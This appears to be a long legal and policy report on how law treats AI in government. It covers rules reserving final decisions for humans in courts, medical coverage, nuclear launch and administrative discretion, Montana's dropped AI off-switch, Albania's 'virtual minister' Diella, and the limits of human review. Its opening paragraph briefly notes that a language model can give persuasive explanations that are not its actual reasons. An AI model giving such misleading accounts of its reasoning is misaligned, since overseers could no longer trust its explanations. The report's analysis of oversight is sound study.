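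It is hard to know whether the reasons a language model gives are its actual reasons, because it can produce a persuasive explanation for almost any decision, including one it reached on other grounds. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings and written reasoning will eventually reveal more about its reasons than anyone can learn about a human official's. If they do, this part of administrative law might work better for machines than for people.

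A different objection is that Coglianese and Lehr are right about the law, and that this is worrying. In a lecture published by the Institute for Law & AI, a former Justice Department lawyer argues that AI could extend presidential power using existing tools while staying comfortably within current constitutional doctrine. The nondelegation doctrines stop Congress from giving away its lawmaking power and private parties from governing, but they don't stop a president from replacing most of an agency's civil servants with software.

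### Tool, contractor or official?

If AI is a tool, the rules on contractors don't apply. The official makes the decision with the help of software, as she might use a spreadsheet, and she is responsible for it. Treating AI as a tool makes sense when the system has a narrow task and an objective the agency set itself. It works poorly when the official could not have reached the decision alone and cannot tell whether the software got it right, because she is then responsible for a decision she doesn't control.

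If AI is a contractor, or the product of one, agencies could not use it for any inherently governmental function, even drafting their letters to Congress. They would have to supervise its work on closely associated functions and keep enough staff to manage without it. Treating AI this way fits better when an agency rents a general-purpose model from a company. But it is far from settled that a company selling access to a model is performing the function rather than supplying equipment. *Agentic AI in Government Innovation* (Green and Hahm, 2026) notes that federal bodies are rapidly adopting such systems, and finds it less clear how existing rules on oversight, procurement and accountability apply.

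The contractor reading also leaves a gap if an agency downloads a model with freely available weights, runs it on its own computers and has its own staff maintain it. The contractor rules would not apply because no contractor would be doing the work, even though the model might be identical to one the agency could have rented.

Treating AI as an official would require the most legal change. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, anyone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant federal authority must be properly appointed, which by default means by the president with the Senate's consent. The clause is meant to keep people who carry out the law accountable to elected politicians. Software can't meaningfully be dismissed in disgrace or called to explain itself to a Senate committee, so appointing it would achieve little of that accountability. Treating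 AI as an official would also violate the FAIR Act's requirement that federal employees do reserved work, unless Congress redefined "employee".

A court need not accept the label an agency prefers. Congress declared by statute that Amtrak, the passenger railway, was not part of the government. The Supreme Court twice held that Amtrak was part of the government for constitutional purposes, because the government had created the company and controlled its board. A court that applied the same reasoning to AI would ask who set the system's task, who can change it, and whether the official could have decided otherwise.

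### What to copy, and what to change

The procurement rules are most useful where they divide a function into activities. Within a federal disability programme, sorting the post is routine, collecting medical records is information-gathering, and deciding who qualifies is reserved. An agency that classed the whole programme as one function would have to either reserve the sorting of post or hand over decisions about who qualifies.

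The idea of a specified range also applies well to software. Illinois already uses something like it for its food-aid robot, which may process only reports where nothing has changed. It would be sensible to add the FCC's rule for its private helper, which requires unclear rules to be referred to an official. Software could then not decide what an unclear rule means for thousands of claimants without an official noticing.

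The exemption for advice is harder to justify for AI systems. It made sense when a contractor's report took months to write and was one of several on an official's desk. An AI system can advise every caseworker on every file, and RAND's work on agenda control suggests that it may shape decisions mainly through the options it leaves out. The standard on pre-empting an official's decision could cover this, but an agency would have to apply it to whole streams of recommendations rather than individual reports.

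Agencies would also need to know where they use AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports that 41 agencies documented more than 3,600 uses in 2025, 69% more than the year before, including some in benefits delivery, health care and law enforcement. Some agencies do not give each use its own identifier, so outsiders cannot track a system from year to year to see whether its role has grown, a problem similar to one with the FAIR Act's lists.

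The FAIR Act reserves work for federal employees to keep it from private firms. An employee who signs whatever the software produces arguably satisfies that wording. A rule written for AI would also have to specify what the person must do herself, such as choosing the objective, considering alternatives and interpreting unclear rules.

Of the policy letter's requirements, internal capability comes closest to what RAND calls reversibility capacity, but it is weaker. An agency must be able to continue its critical work if a contractor defaults, and it may use its own staff, another contractor or both. An agency that switched overnight from one company's model to another's would meet that part of the standard, even if none of its employees could still do the work by hand.

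## Which decisions does the law now reserve from AI?

As of December 2026, laws and official statements mostly reserve final decisions for people: a judge's ruling, a Californian health insurer's refusal to cover treatment, and the use of nuclear weapons. Germany also bars software from issuing many government decisions on its own when officials have discretion over them. A Montana bill would have required operators of critical infrastructure to be able to switch AI off, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. None of these rules reserves a whole function of the state for people, and only California's carries penalties. Very few such rules apply to the economy.

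### Judges and their rulings

Italy has the most detailed rule for courts. Its Law 132, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), took effect on 10 October 2025. Under Article 15, every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings is "sempre riservata al magistrato" (always reserved to the magistrate). In Italy, "magistrato" covers prosecutors as well as judges.

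Article 15 requires the judge to assess the evidence as well as decide the case. If software read 3,000 pages of bank records in a fraud trial and concluded that the defendant moved the money, a judge who accepted this without examining it would probably breach the article, even if she wrote the judgment herself. Flick points out in *Intelligenza artificiale e processo* that the article reserves the judge's evaluation and decision but not judicial activity as such, so software may still search and sort the material. The judge might then never learn about transfers that the software left out. De Robbio (2026), in *L'intelligenza artificiale e il lavoro del giudice*, counts research through AI-run databases among the risks to judges' independence.

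Until the EU's AI Act takes full effect, the Ministry of Justice must also authorise any trial or use of AI in Italy's ordinary courts. This is a rare example of the "if" in Muller's phrase, since an identifiable authority decides whether the courts can use the software at all. It also gives a minister some power over judges' tools, which may weaken their independence.

It is unclear what duty Article 15 adds, because Article 3 of the same law creates no new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act. Perhaps Article 3 protects the companies that supply software, while Article 15 binds the judges who use it. Galgani (2026), in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"*, finds deep uncertainty about how to interpret and apply the law.

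The EU's reservation is in *Recital 61* of the EU AI Act (2024), which accepts AI as a support for judges but adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital guides how courts interpret a law but does not itself create a duty. The Act's binding text only classifies software that helps judges research and apply the law as high-risk, which makes it subject to the human oversight duties in Article 14. Rivacrugnola (2026) argues that the Act as a whole nevertheless implies a reservation for judges, and that Italy has made it explicit.

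Recital 61 excludes purely ancillary tasks, such as removing names from published judgments, from the high-risk category. Drafting is harder to classify. The European Commission's AI Act service desk gives the example of a system that uses the outcomes of similar cases to suggest passages for the final decision. That system is high-risk, and its developer cannot avoid the label by presenting it as several harmless modules.

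In China, the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) bar AI from deciding in a judge's place "in any case", however far the technology advances. Judges may use AI results only for reference, and any user may refuse the software or stop using it. The Opinions have modest legal force, though. The Blavatnik School of Government describes them as guidance and notes that China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings.

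The Chinese court also wants AI to draft legal documents and to give warnings when a judge departs from the usual criteria. Judges are free to ignore the warnings, but the court lists them under judicial management, so a judge's superiors may well see them too. Following the software could then become the easier course, as it did for advisers in Poland's employment offices.

### Refusals of medical care

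Of the rules in this section, only California's carries serious penalties. *California SB 1120* (2024) applies to health plans and insurers that check whether a treatment is medically necessary before they cover it. Their software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

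The Act requires a professional's decision mainly for refusals. Staff without a medical licence may approve a request, and the Act does not clearly stop software from doing the same. If a plan receives 1,000 requests a day and software can approve 850 of them, physicians have 150 left to study. Treating refusals more strictly makes sense if wrongful refusals are the main danger. One sentence says that only a professional may make "a determination of medical necessity", which by itself would cover approvals too. But it refers back to the provision on refusals, so it seems more likely to cover only those.

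The ban on delay is harder to apply. Software that approves easy requests at once and sends the rest to a physician makes some patients wait longer than others. The plan must normally decide within five business days, or 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. It is unclear whether waiting in the physician's queue counts as a delay by the software.

The state regulator may impose a penalty for each failure, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, a wilful violation by a health plan would be a crime. Plans must open their software to inspection. When they write to a doctor to refuse, delay or modify care, they must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Doctors can then call to question a refusal, which makes refusals harder to rubber-stamp.

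Article 7 of Italy's Law 132 allows AI to support prevention, diagnosis and treatment, but always leaves the decision to medical professionals. California's SB 1120 would not stop a doctor from letting software choose a treatment, because it only governs how insurers review requests for care.

### The decision to use nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, US president Joe Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The two countries had not made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). The commitment is one sentence long and includes no way to check whether either country keeps it.

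U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence authorisation act, similarly makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The section uses "should not", which is weaker than "must not", and sets no penalty. It also supports using AI in early warning networks and military planning.

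Suppose an AI early-warning system reports 40 incoming missiles, another system recommends one of three responses, and the president has eight minutes to choose. A human decides and human officers carry out the order, so the United States has arguably complied with both texts. But the president cannot check the report in that time and does not know which responses the software discarded.

In June 2026 a Senate committee proposed a firmer rule in its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would categorically prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It leaves out the ban on AI choosing nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. In October, the Center for American Progress was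 still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include robust limits in the final act.

For other weapons, the committee would mostly protect humans' ability to intervene. Systems would need human supervision, a way to stop them, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how they selected targets. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The office that would test them faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

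The understanding with China may need renewing. The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026) reports that members of Congress Ted Lieu and Ed Markey wrote to President Trump in September 2026, asking him to seek Xi's commitment to human control of nuclear launches. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority will mean nothing unless governments turn the broad political principle into operational safeguards.

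### Officials' discretion

Under Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, as worded in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision allows it and there is neither discretion nor a margin of assessment ("weder ein Ermessen noch ein Beurteilungsspielraum"). The section dates from 1 January 2017, according to Ludwigs and Velling, several months before the EESC's opinion.

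*Ermessen* is discretion over what to do, for example whether to make an owner pull down a garage built without permission. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is room to judge whether a case meets a legal standard, such as whether an exam answer deserves a pass. Gesetze Bayern's *Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets the regional broadcaster issue fee notices without human involvement provided that neither is involved, which is normally the case for broadcasting fees.

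The German test has the advantage of depending on the kind of decision rather than the software's accuracy, so even a more accurate model may not be used to exercise discretion. The test resembles the discretion test for US contractors, but parliament put it in a statute, and a person can ask an administrative court to annul an unlawful decision.

Section 35a's main weakness is that it covers only fully automated decisions. It doesn't apply if an official confirms each decision with a click, even if software weighed all the considerations.

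Legislators can also make a decision automatable by removing officials' discretion. Suppose a law allows officials to reduce a fee in cases of hardship, and parliament replaces this with a 50% reduction for everyone who earns less than €15,000. The new rule is more predictable, and software can apply it without an official. But officials can no longer reduce the fee for a woman who earns €15,100 and has just paid for an operation.

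Section 35a does not cover every office either. Tax and social security have separate procedural codes with their own provisions on automation, so Section 35a probably would not apply to the benefits agency described earlier. EU law does not fill the gap. *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law* finds that the Act does not directly address the use of AI for discretionary decisions or the legal basis that automated decisions need.

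Lawyers in Italy and Spain call a protected area of this kind a "reserve of humanity" (*riserva di umanità* or *reserva de humanidad*). Spanish administrative law scholars have mostly developed the idea for discretionary decisions. The Italian legislature made it broader and vaguer. Article 14 of Law 132 lets public bodies use AI only to support their decisions, and requires them to respect the decision-making power of the person in charge, who remains solely responsible for the result.

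This applies to both routine and discretionary decisions. It could leave a caseworker solely responsible for a refusal she had no time to check. Public bodies must take measures, including training, to ensure that AI is used responsibly, but they must do so with their existing staff and money.

### Montana's missing off switch

Montana's legislators considered protecting people's ability to take back control of critical infrastructure that AI wholly or partly controls. The original text of the *Right to Compute Act* (2025) required the company or body using the system to be able to disable it and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", and to review and test a plan every year for running the facility without AI. These requirements are very close to what RAND calls reversibility capacity, and closer than anything in the other laws described here.

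Legislators then removed the duty, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The law, in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), now requires only that the operator develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system, and that the policy take account of a recognised framework. A plan the operator prepared under federal requirements is enough.

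The Act covers AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but does not define that phrase. A system that adjusts the chlorine in a town's water may make thousands of small changes a day, none of which looks consequential until one goes wrong. The Act has no penalty for an operator without a policy.

The Act may also make it harder to reserve functions for humans later. Its main purpose is to protect a right to own and use computing resources, so government restrictions that infringe on this right must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. The original bill listed the ability to return a facility to human control as one such interest. The enacted version replaced this with a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a state agency could still defend a shutdown rule, but without its best argument. A similar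 bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, also calls only for risk management policies in the version a House committee reported.

Power grids have an older kind of protection. North American reliability standards require grid operators to staff their control rooms with certified people, but do not specify which decisions those people must make themselves.

### How much of the work people keep

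Article 13 of Italy's Law 132 comes closest to reserving most of a job for humans. Members of the intellectual professions, such as lawyers and accountants, may use AI only for instrumental and supporting tasks, and human intellectual work must predominate. They must also tell clients which AI systems they use.

The meaning of "predominate" is unclear here. Suppose software drafts a 40-page contract in two minutes and a lawyer spends an hour checking it. Human work predominates if a court compares time spent, but hardly if it compares pages written.

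| What people keep | Rules | Penalty in the text |
|---|---|---|
| The final decision | EU recital 61 and China's 2022 opinions (courts); the US-China statement and US section 1638 (nuclear weapons); Italy's Article 7 (medicine) | None |
| The final decision, at least when it is a refusal | California's SB 1120 | Administrative penalties; a crime if wilful |
| The assessment of law and evidence, and the final decision | Italy's Article 15 (courts) | None |
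| The exercise of discretion | Germany's section 35a | None |
| The ability to shut AI down | Montana's original bill | None; legislators removed the duty |
| Most of the work | Italy's Article 13 (professions) | None |

No rule in the table creates a reserved function in the full sense. Even Article 13 protects only the share of work that people do on each job, so a profession could comply while losing the ability to work without AI.

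California's rule is among the narrowest, which probably helps explain why it has penalties. A refusal of care has a date, a patient and a professional's name on the letter. An inspector would find it much harder to prove that a judge had not really assessed the evidence.

### Why courts and nuclear weapons came first

Court decisions were easier to reserve for humans because constitutions already assigned them to judges. De Robbio treats Law 132 as a new test of Article 101 of Italy's constitution, which makes judges subject only to the law. If software effectively decided cases, judges would also be subject to whoever designed it. Legislators could therefore present the reservation as a restatement of an old principle, and they did not have to hire anyone because the judges were already in place.

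Nuclear weapons are an unusually easy case politically. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people, and nobody could reverse it. The decision to launch is also extremely rare, so reserving it for humans changes almost nothing in ordinary years, and no company loses a market. Each country would suffer from the other's false alarm, and Sullivan placed the Lima statement among the areas where American and Chinese interests align.

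These advantages apply mainly to the final decision. Both governments want better early warning and faster planning, and courts want to clear their backlogs, so they have reasons to automate the steps before that decision. The reservations are formally strongest for the final decision, where people were least likely to give up control anyway.

### What remains open

None of the rules above stops software from drafting regulations or national budgets, or requires people to direct research on new AI systems. Italy's Law 132 also excludes national defence and intelligence work, which must still respect constitutional rights.

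The gap is widest in the economy. Apart from the professional services in Italy's Article 13, the rules in the table do not cover lending, investment, pricing, payment systems or the management of companies. Kulveit and colleagues would restrict AI's ownership of assets and participation in markets, but no rule described here restricts either. Companies make far more decisions than courts do, and a firm that waits for human approval may lose business to one that doesn't. Economic decisions are also harder to identify, since a supermarket's prices, for example, may come from a thousand small adjustments rather than a single act that a law could reserve.

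Company law contains a few older requirements that humans hold certain positions. Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, requires every member of a company's board to be a natural person. But directors can satisfy this requirement while approving whatever strategy their software recommends.

Some legislators have started with employment. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence legislative efforts increase across the US* describes a 2026 California bill, SB 947, that would bar employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The bill has much the same weakness as the ILO's recommendation on final decisions.

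## What happens when an AI system is given public office?

So far, AI systems in public office have had titles but no legal power of their own. The best-known is Diella, which Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented in September 2025 as the minister who would run public tenders. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be people, so presidential decrees made Rama responsible for Diella instead. In October 2026 the Constitutional Court left those decrees in force. It said that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers, and treated Diella as a software platform, not an official.

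### What Rama promised

Diella started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. Fortune (2025) reports that the government created it with Microsoft. On 11 September, four months after a big election victory, Rama introduced it as a member of his new cabinet. According to Dawn, he said Diella would decide all public tenders and make them "100-percent corruption-free".

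The corruption he wanted to tackle is real. *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) cites figures showing that prosecutors have pursued 30 former high officials in corruption cases and courts have convicted ten. Transparency International ranks Albania 91st of 182 countries for perceived corruption, and the government hopes to join the EU by 2030.

### Who was responsible in law

President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama by decree on 12 September and the cabinet by a second decree on 15 September. Neither decree appointed Diella to any office. The disputed provisions made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", according to JavaNews.al's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026). DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers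 to be a natural person. The law firm Akin describes the appointment as symbolic in *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*.

Official publications have been less precise. The Albanian Government's list of ministers refers to a virtual *ministry*, while its profile of Diella uses the title "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence". Neither term is accurate, because Diella was not a person or an organisation with staff and a budget.

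On 18 September Rama gave Diella the floor in parliament. An avatar in traditional dress appeared on the screens and told lawmakers, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition boycotted the vote on the government's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had created a distraction, since the opposition debated an avatar instead of the programme.

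### What Diella has done since

By September 2025, Diella had handled 972,000 interactions on e-Albania, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal. It did nearly all of this work as an assistant, before it was given the title of minister. A month later, the government had given no details of its training data, its code or how people supervised it, and the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj called it "just a chatbot". Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, found no public evidence in February that Diella had begun making decisions by itself. Diella also won an award for government innovation in Dubai that month.

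The avatar's face and voice belong to the actor Anila Bisha. She says she agreed in December 2024 to their use for the e-Albania assistant for one year, and that nobody told her they would be used for a minister. Her complaint depends on the difference between the two roles, since the assistant answers questions about forms and a minister speaks for the state. She is suing for €1 million, and the government says her claim has no basis.

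On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new system of centralised procurement. Its information agency, MIA, says in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* that technology will support every step of the process but humans will make the decisions. That is close to the opposite of what Rama promised in 2025. Diella is still called a minister, however, including in the headline of the public broadcaster's report by Kalemi (2026), *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* ("Minister Diella presents the new model of Centralised Procurement"). Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

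Albania's reorganisation of who handles purchasing may matter more than either avatar. In a speech on procurement, the government said it had moved purchasing from ministries and main agencies to a specialised central body. It said many of the failings it had seen came from a lack of expertise, not corruption. Software could also help with the lack of expertise, but as a tool for trained buyers.

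Rama has also promised 83 AI assistants for individual members of parliament by the end of 2026. They would brief members on sessions they missed and suggest responses during debates, according to McCarthy Tétrault, a law firm. The assistants have attracted less attention than the minister but could have more influence, because suggesting what members say in debates gives them some control over the agenda.

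### The agency behind it

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) oversees Diella and manages the state's IT systems. The Tirana Times reports that in December 2025 a special court ordered measures against eight people in a corruption investigation, including house arrest for the agency's director and deputy director. Prosecutors suspect the two of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders. Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest* reports 12 suspect tenders, mainly for high-value server maintenance contracts, with the winners allegedly chosen in advance.

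The case was still open in November 2026. The Supreme Court had replaced the former director's house arrest with a duty to report to the police twice a month, and she may not leave the country, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. BalkanWeb reports that Rama has defended her and calls the agency a success story.

These are allegations, and none concerns Diella itself, but they show a weakness in the idea of an incorruptible minister. Suppose three firms could maintain a ministry's servers, but an official writes a requirement that only one of them meets. Software that scores the bids correctly will still award the contract to that firm.

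### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the provisions on Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure, given the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor any law, and bypassed the rules for appointing ministers.

The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. In its statement, printed in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the court called the issue new and said that using AI cannot change the constitutional order for exercising public powers, responsibility and accountability. It also said that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace those powers. The court derived both points from the rule of law and the principle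 of legality.

The deputies lost anyway, because the court found that none of the three powers it considered allowed it to review the provisions.

The court can review *normative acts*, meaning general rules. The provisions on Diella applied to one named person, the prime minister, and in the court's view created no new powers or structures by themselves.

The court can settle disputes over powers between branches of the state. The deputies said the president had intruded on the powers of the prime minister, the cabinet and parliament. The court accepted that this might be such a dispute, but a fifth of the deputies could bring it only if they identified a power of their own that the decrees had infringed.

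The court can also review whether a constitutional official, such as a minister, is eligible for office. In this case it found no official to review. Its full reasoning, published on 9 November, describes the virtual minister as a program with no legal capacity and no ability to act independently, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Diella is a tool for processing data in tenders. It is not a ministry either, because it has no organisation, finances or legal responsibility of its own. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

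The last ground is awkward. The deputies complained that something that isn't a person was among the ministers, and the court replied that the rules on who may be a minister don't apply to Diella because it isn't a person. By this reasoning, the court could review the appointment of a 17-year-old as minister but not the announcement of a machine as one. That makes sense if Diella has no power, because then there is no appointment to annul, but it would make much less sense if officials began to treat the system's rankings of bids as final.

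### What the ruling leaves open

The court did not have to decide how much of a decision a person must make. It is therefore unclear whether a tool has "replaced" a procurement committee's power if the committee signs Diella's ranking after looking at it for a minute. An American court might well say it has not, since formal approval was enough in the FCC case. The Albanian principle could support a stricter answer, but nobody has tested it on an actual contract.

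It is also unclear who could bring a better case. Parliament or the cabinet might have standing in a dispute over powers, but Rama's party controls both. A firm that lost a tender might do better in the ordinary courts, where it could argue that no person with legal authority had chosen the winner. But the firm would need to know how the system was used in the decision, and the government had disclosed very little about that.

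EU law may not help. DW reports that the AI Act classifies systems like Diella as high-risk, but procurement is not among the eight areas in the Act's Annex III, and Albania is not yet an EU member.

### Titles elsewhere

In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that its National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. This title is more accurate than Diella's because it makes clear that the system only advises. But Emirati voters already had no power to remove the ministers it advises, so the appointment put less electoral accountability at risk.

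Some candidates have promised to go further. In 2024 Victor Miller stood for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and said he would let a chatbot called VIC make all the decisions while he did whatever the law required a person to do. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a human could stand. Miller's own name stayed on the ballot, and he won about 3% of the vote. That year Steve Endacott also stood for the British parliament in Brighton as "AI Steve". His chatbot would gather residents' views and turn them into policies for volunteers to approve or reject, and Endacott would vote accordingly. He received 179 votes.

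| System | Title | Advice | Binding power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diella (Albania) | "Minister" in official publicity | Support for procurement staff | None; Rama is responsible |
| National AI System (UAE) | Advisory member of the cabinet | Analysis for ministers and boards | None |
| VIC (Cheyenne) | None; Miller was the candidate | Every decision of the mayor's office | None in law, but all of it in practice if Miller had won and kept his word |
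| AI Steve (Brighton) | Campaign name of a human candidate | Policies based on residents' views | None; Endacott would have cast the vote |

The system with the highest title in the table has little visible influence, while the one that would have had the most influence held no title. A law that only barred machines from holding office would not have stopped any of these arrangements, though it might have prevented the publicity in Albania.

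### Why political authority might belong to people

One argument for reserving political authority for humans is that they can be punished. Voters can remove a minister, and a court can imprison her, so she has reasons to behave. Software has no career or liberty to lose. Its operators can retrain or delete it, but this is a repair and won't deter the next system. Diella wants nothing for itself, which makes it hard to bribe but also impossible to punish. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW, "A minister is accountable to citizens — something no algorithm can be."

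Officials also owe people reasons for their decisions. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* argues that AI-assisted government is democratically legitimate only if an identifiable person has authority over each decision and the public can see enough to contest it. Its main example is COMPAS, commercial software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that COMPAS was opaque but rejected a challenge to its use. A defendant whose sentence partly reflects such a score can appeal, but he cannot challenge a calculation that neither he nor the judge has seen.

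The argument from self-government would apply even to a system that was never wrong and always explained its decisions. The philosopher David Estlund made the general point in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better than other people does not by itself give anyone the right to rule them. A doctor may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, but he doesn't have to obey her. On this view, citizens are entitled to make their own decisions about taxes or roads, including some bad ones, and a government that rules without their consent takes that right from them even if it rules well.

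The argument from self-government is weaker for some government decisions than for others. People may feel strongly that they govern themselves when they decide whether the country should buy tanks or hospitals, but few feel that way about choosing which firm services a ministry's printers. Public procurement includes both kinds of decision, but Rama's original promise covered only the choice between bidders, where the argument is weakest.

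### The case for the machine

The opposing case starts from the fact that human officials take bribes, favour relatives and get tired, so an application made on Friday afternoon may get a different answer from one made on Monday morning. Officials are also punished less reliably than the first argument implies, because many corrupt officials never face trial and voters must judge everything a government has done with one vote every few years. Being able, in principle, to vote an official out is little comfort to a citizen who lost a fair hearing to a bribe.

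Joseph Raz's theory of authority also offers a philosophical case for giving AI systems public office. Raz argued that an authority is legitimate over people if they act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following it than by relying on their own judgement. Software that picked honest and competent contractors more often than officials did could meet this test for awarding public contracts. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, which leaves much of politics to voters.

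However, consistency also means that one change to the system can bias every decision it makes. For example, software might score two bids out of 100 for price and quality, giving firm A 90 and 60 and firm B 70 and 85. If price counts for 60% of the total, A wins by 78 to 76. If price and quality count equally, B wins by 77.5 to 75. Someone who wants B to win only has to shift the weights by ten percentage points. If every ministry uses the same system, that change will favour firms like B in every tender in the country, and it would cost far less than bribing a hundred separate officials.

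Central software may make corruption more powerful but also easier to detect, because a change to its weights can leave a dated entry in a log, while a hundred officials can trade favours without leaving any trace. This helps only if somebody outside the government can read the log. Brojka also sees digital procurement as a way to increase transparency and oversight. The software does not need to be a minister or have the final say to provide either benefit.

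### A human minister who follows the advice

A government could try to satisfy both sides by appointing a human minister who signs whatever the software recommends, which is roughly what Miller proposed in Cheyenne.

Having such a minister only partly answers the argument from punishment. Voters can remove her, but her successor may inherit the same software and sign the same contract awards. If the software favours a crooked firm and she had no way to notice, punishing her for that award is unfair and won't prevent the next one. It makes more sense to punish her for adopting the software without adequate checks, because that was her choice.

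The official can also give reasons, if only by reading out the explanation on her screen. The Stimson Center would require an identifiable official to document why she approved or rejected an AI-supported decision about someone's life, but she could meet that rule by copying the software's text. She has to give reasons of her own only when a journalist or a losing bidder asks a follow-up question that the text doesn't answer.

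An official who follows an AI's advice is easiest to defend on grounds of self-government, provided that she told voters in advance. Miller told voters when he ran for mayor of Cheyenne. If he had won, they would have chosen to follow a chatbot's advice and could have changed their minds at the next election. Albanians voted in May 2025 and didn't hear about the AI minister until September, so they had no such choice.

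Human ministers already rely on their staff and sign many decisions they have not worked out themselves. If following advice made authority illegitimate, few governments would be legitimate. But a minister's staff can also be held responsible for their actions. Prosecutors can question them, and a court can take away their passports, as happened to the former head of AKSHI. When software replaces the staff, the minister may be the only person left to hold responsible, apart from whoever built and configured the system.

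Rama must answer for Diella's "establishment and functioning". That could mean he is responsible for every tender the system gets wrong, or only for keeping it running.

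## Can human review of individual decisions do the same job?

Human review catches some of a machine's mistakes, but not reliably, and even perfect review would not settle whether the machine should be doing the work. Reviewers often follow the machine's bad advice or override its good advice, and where software handles thousands of cases a day, they may have only seconds for each one. However, a rule about individual decisions can protect the people affected in a way that reserving a function for humans does not by itself.

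### What oversight policies assume

The legal case for review assumes that people can reliably provide the oversight that policies require. Ben Green (2021) tested this assumption against the evidence in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require.

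The first kind has the same gap as Germany's section 35a, since an agency can avoid it by having a person click "approve". Under the second kind, officials use their discretion, but often badly. American judges regularly overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London instead trusted the software too much, judging facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

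Green's other criticism is that a reviewer makes poor software look safe to adopt and then takes the blame when it fails. For example, after Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The chief had authority over whether the department used the system, which the detective had not chosen.

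Agencies also tend to buy software because it outperforms their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. That is probably true of a risk score, but it isn't true of every agency decision. For example, a caseworker who has just spoken to a claimant can easily tell that a record listing the claimant as dead is wrong.

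### Experiments on following and overriding AI

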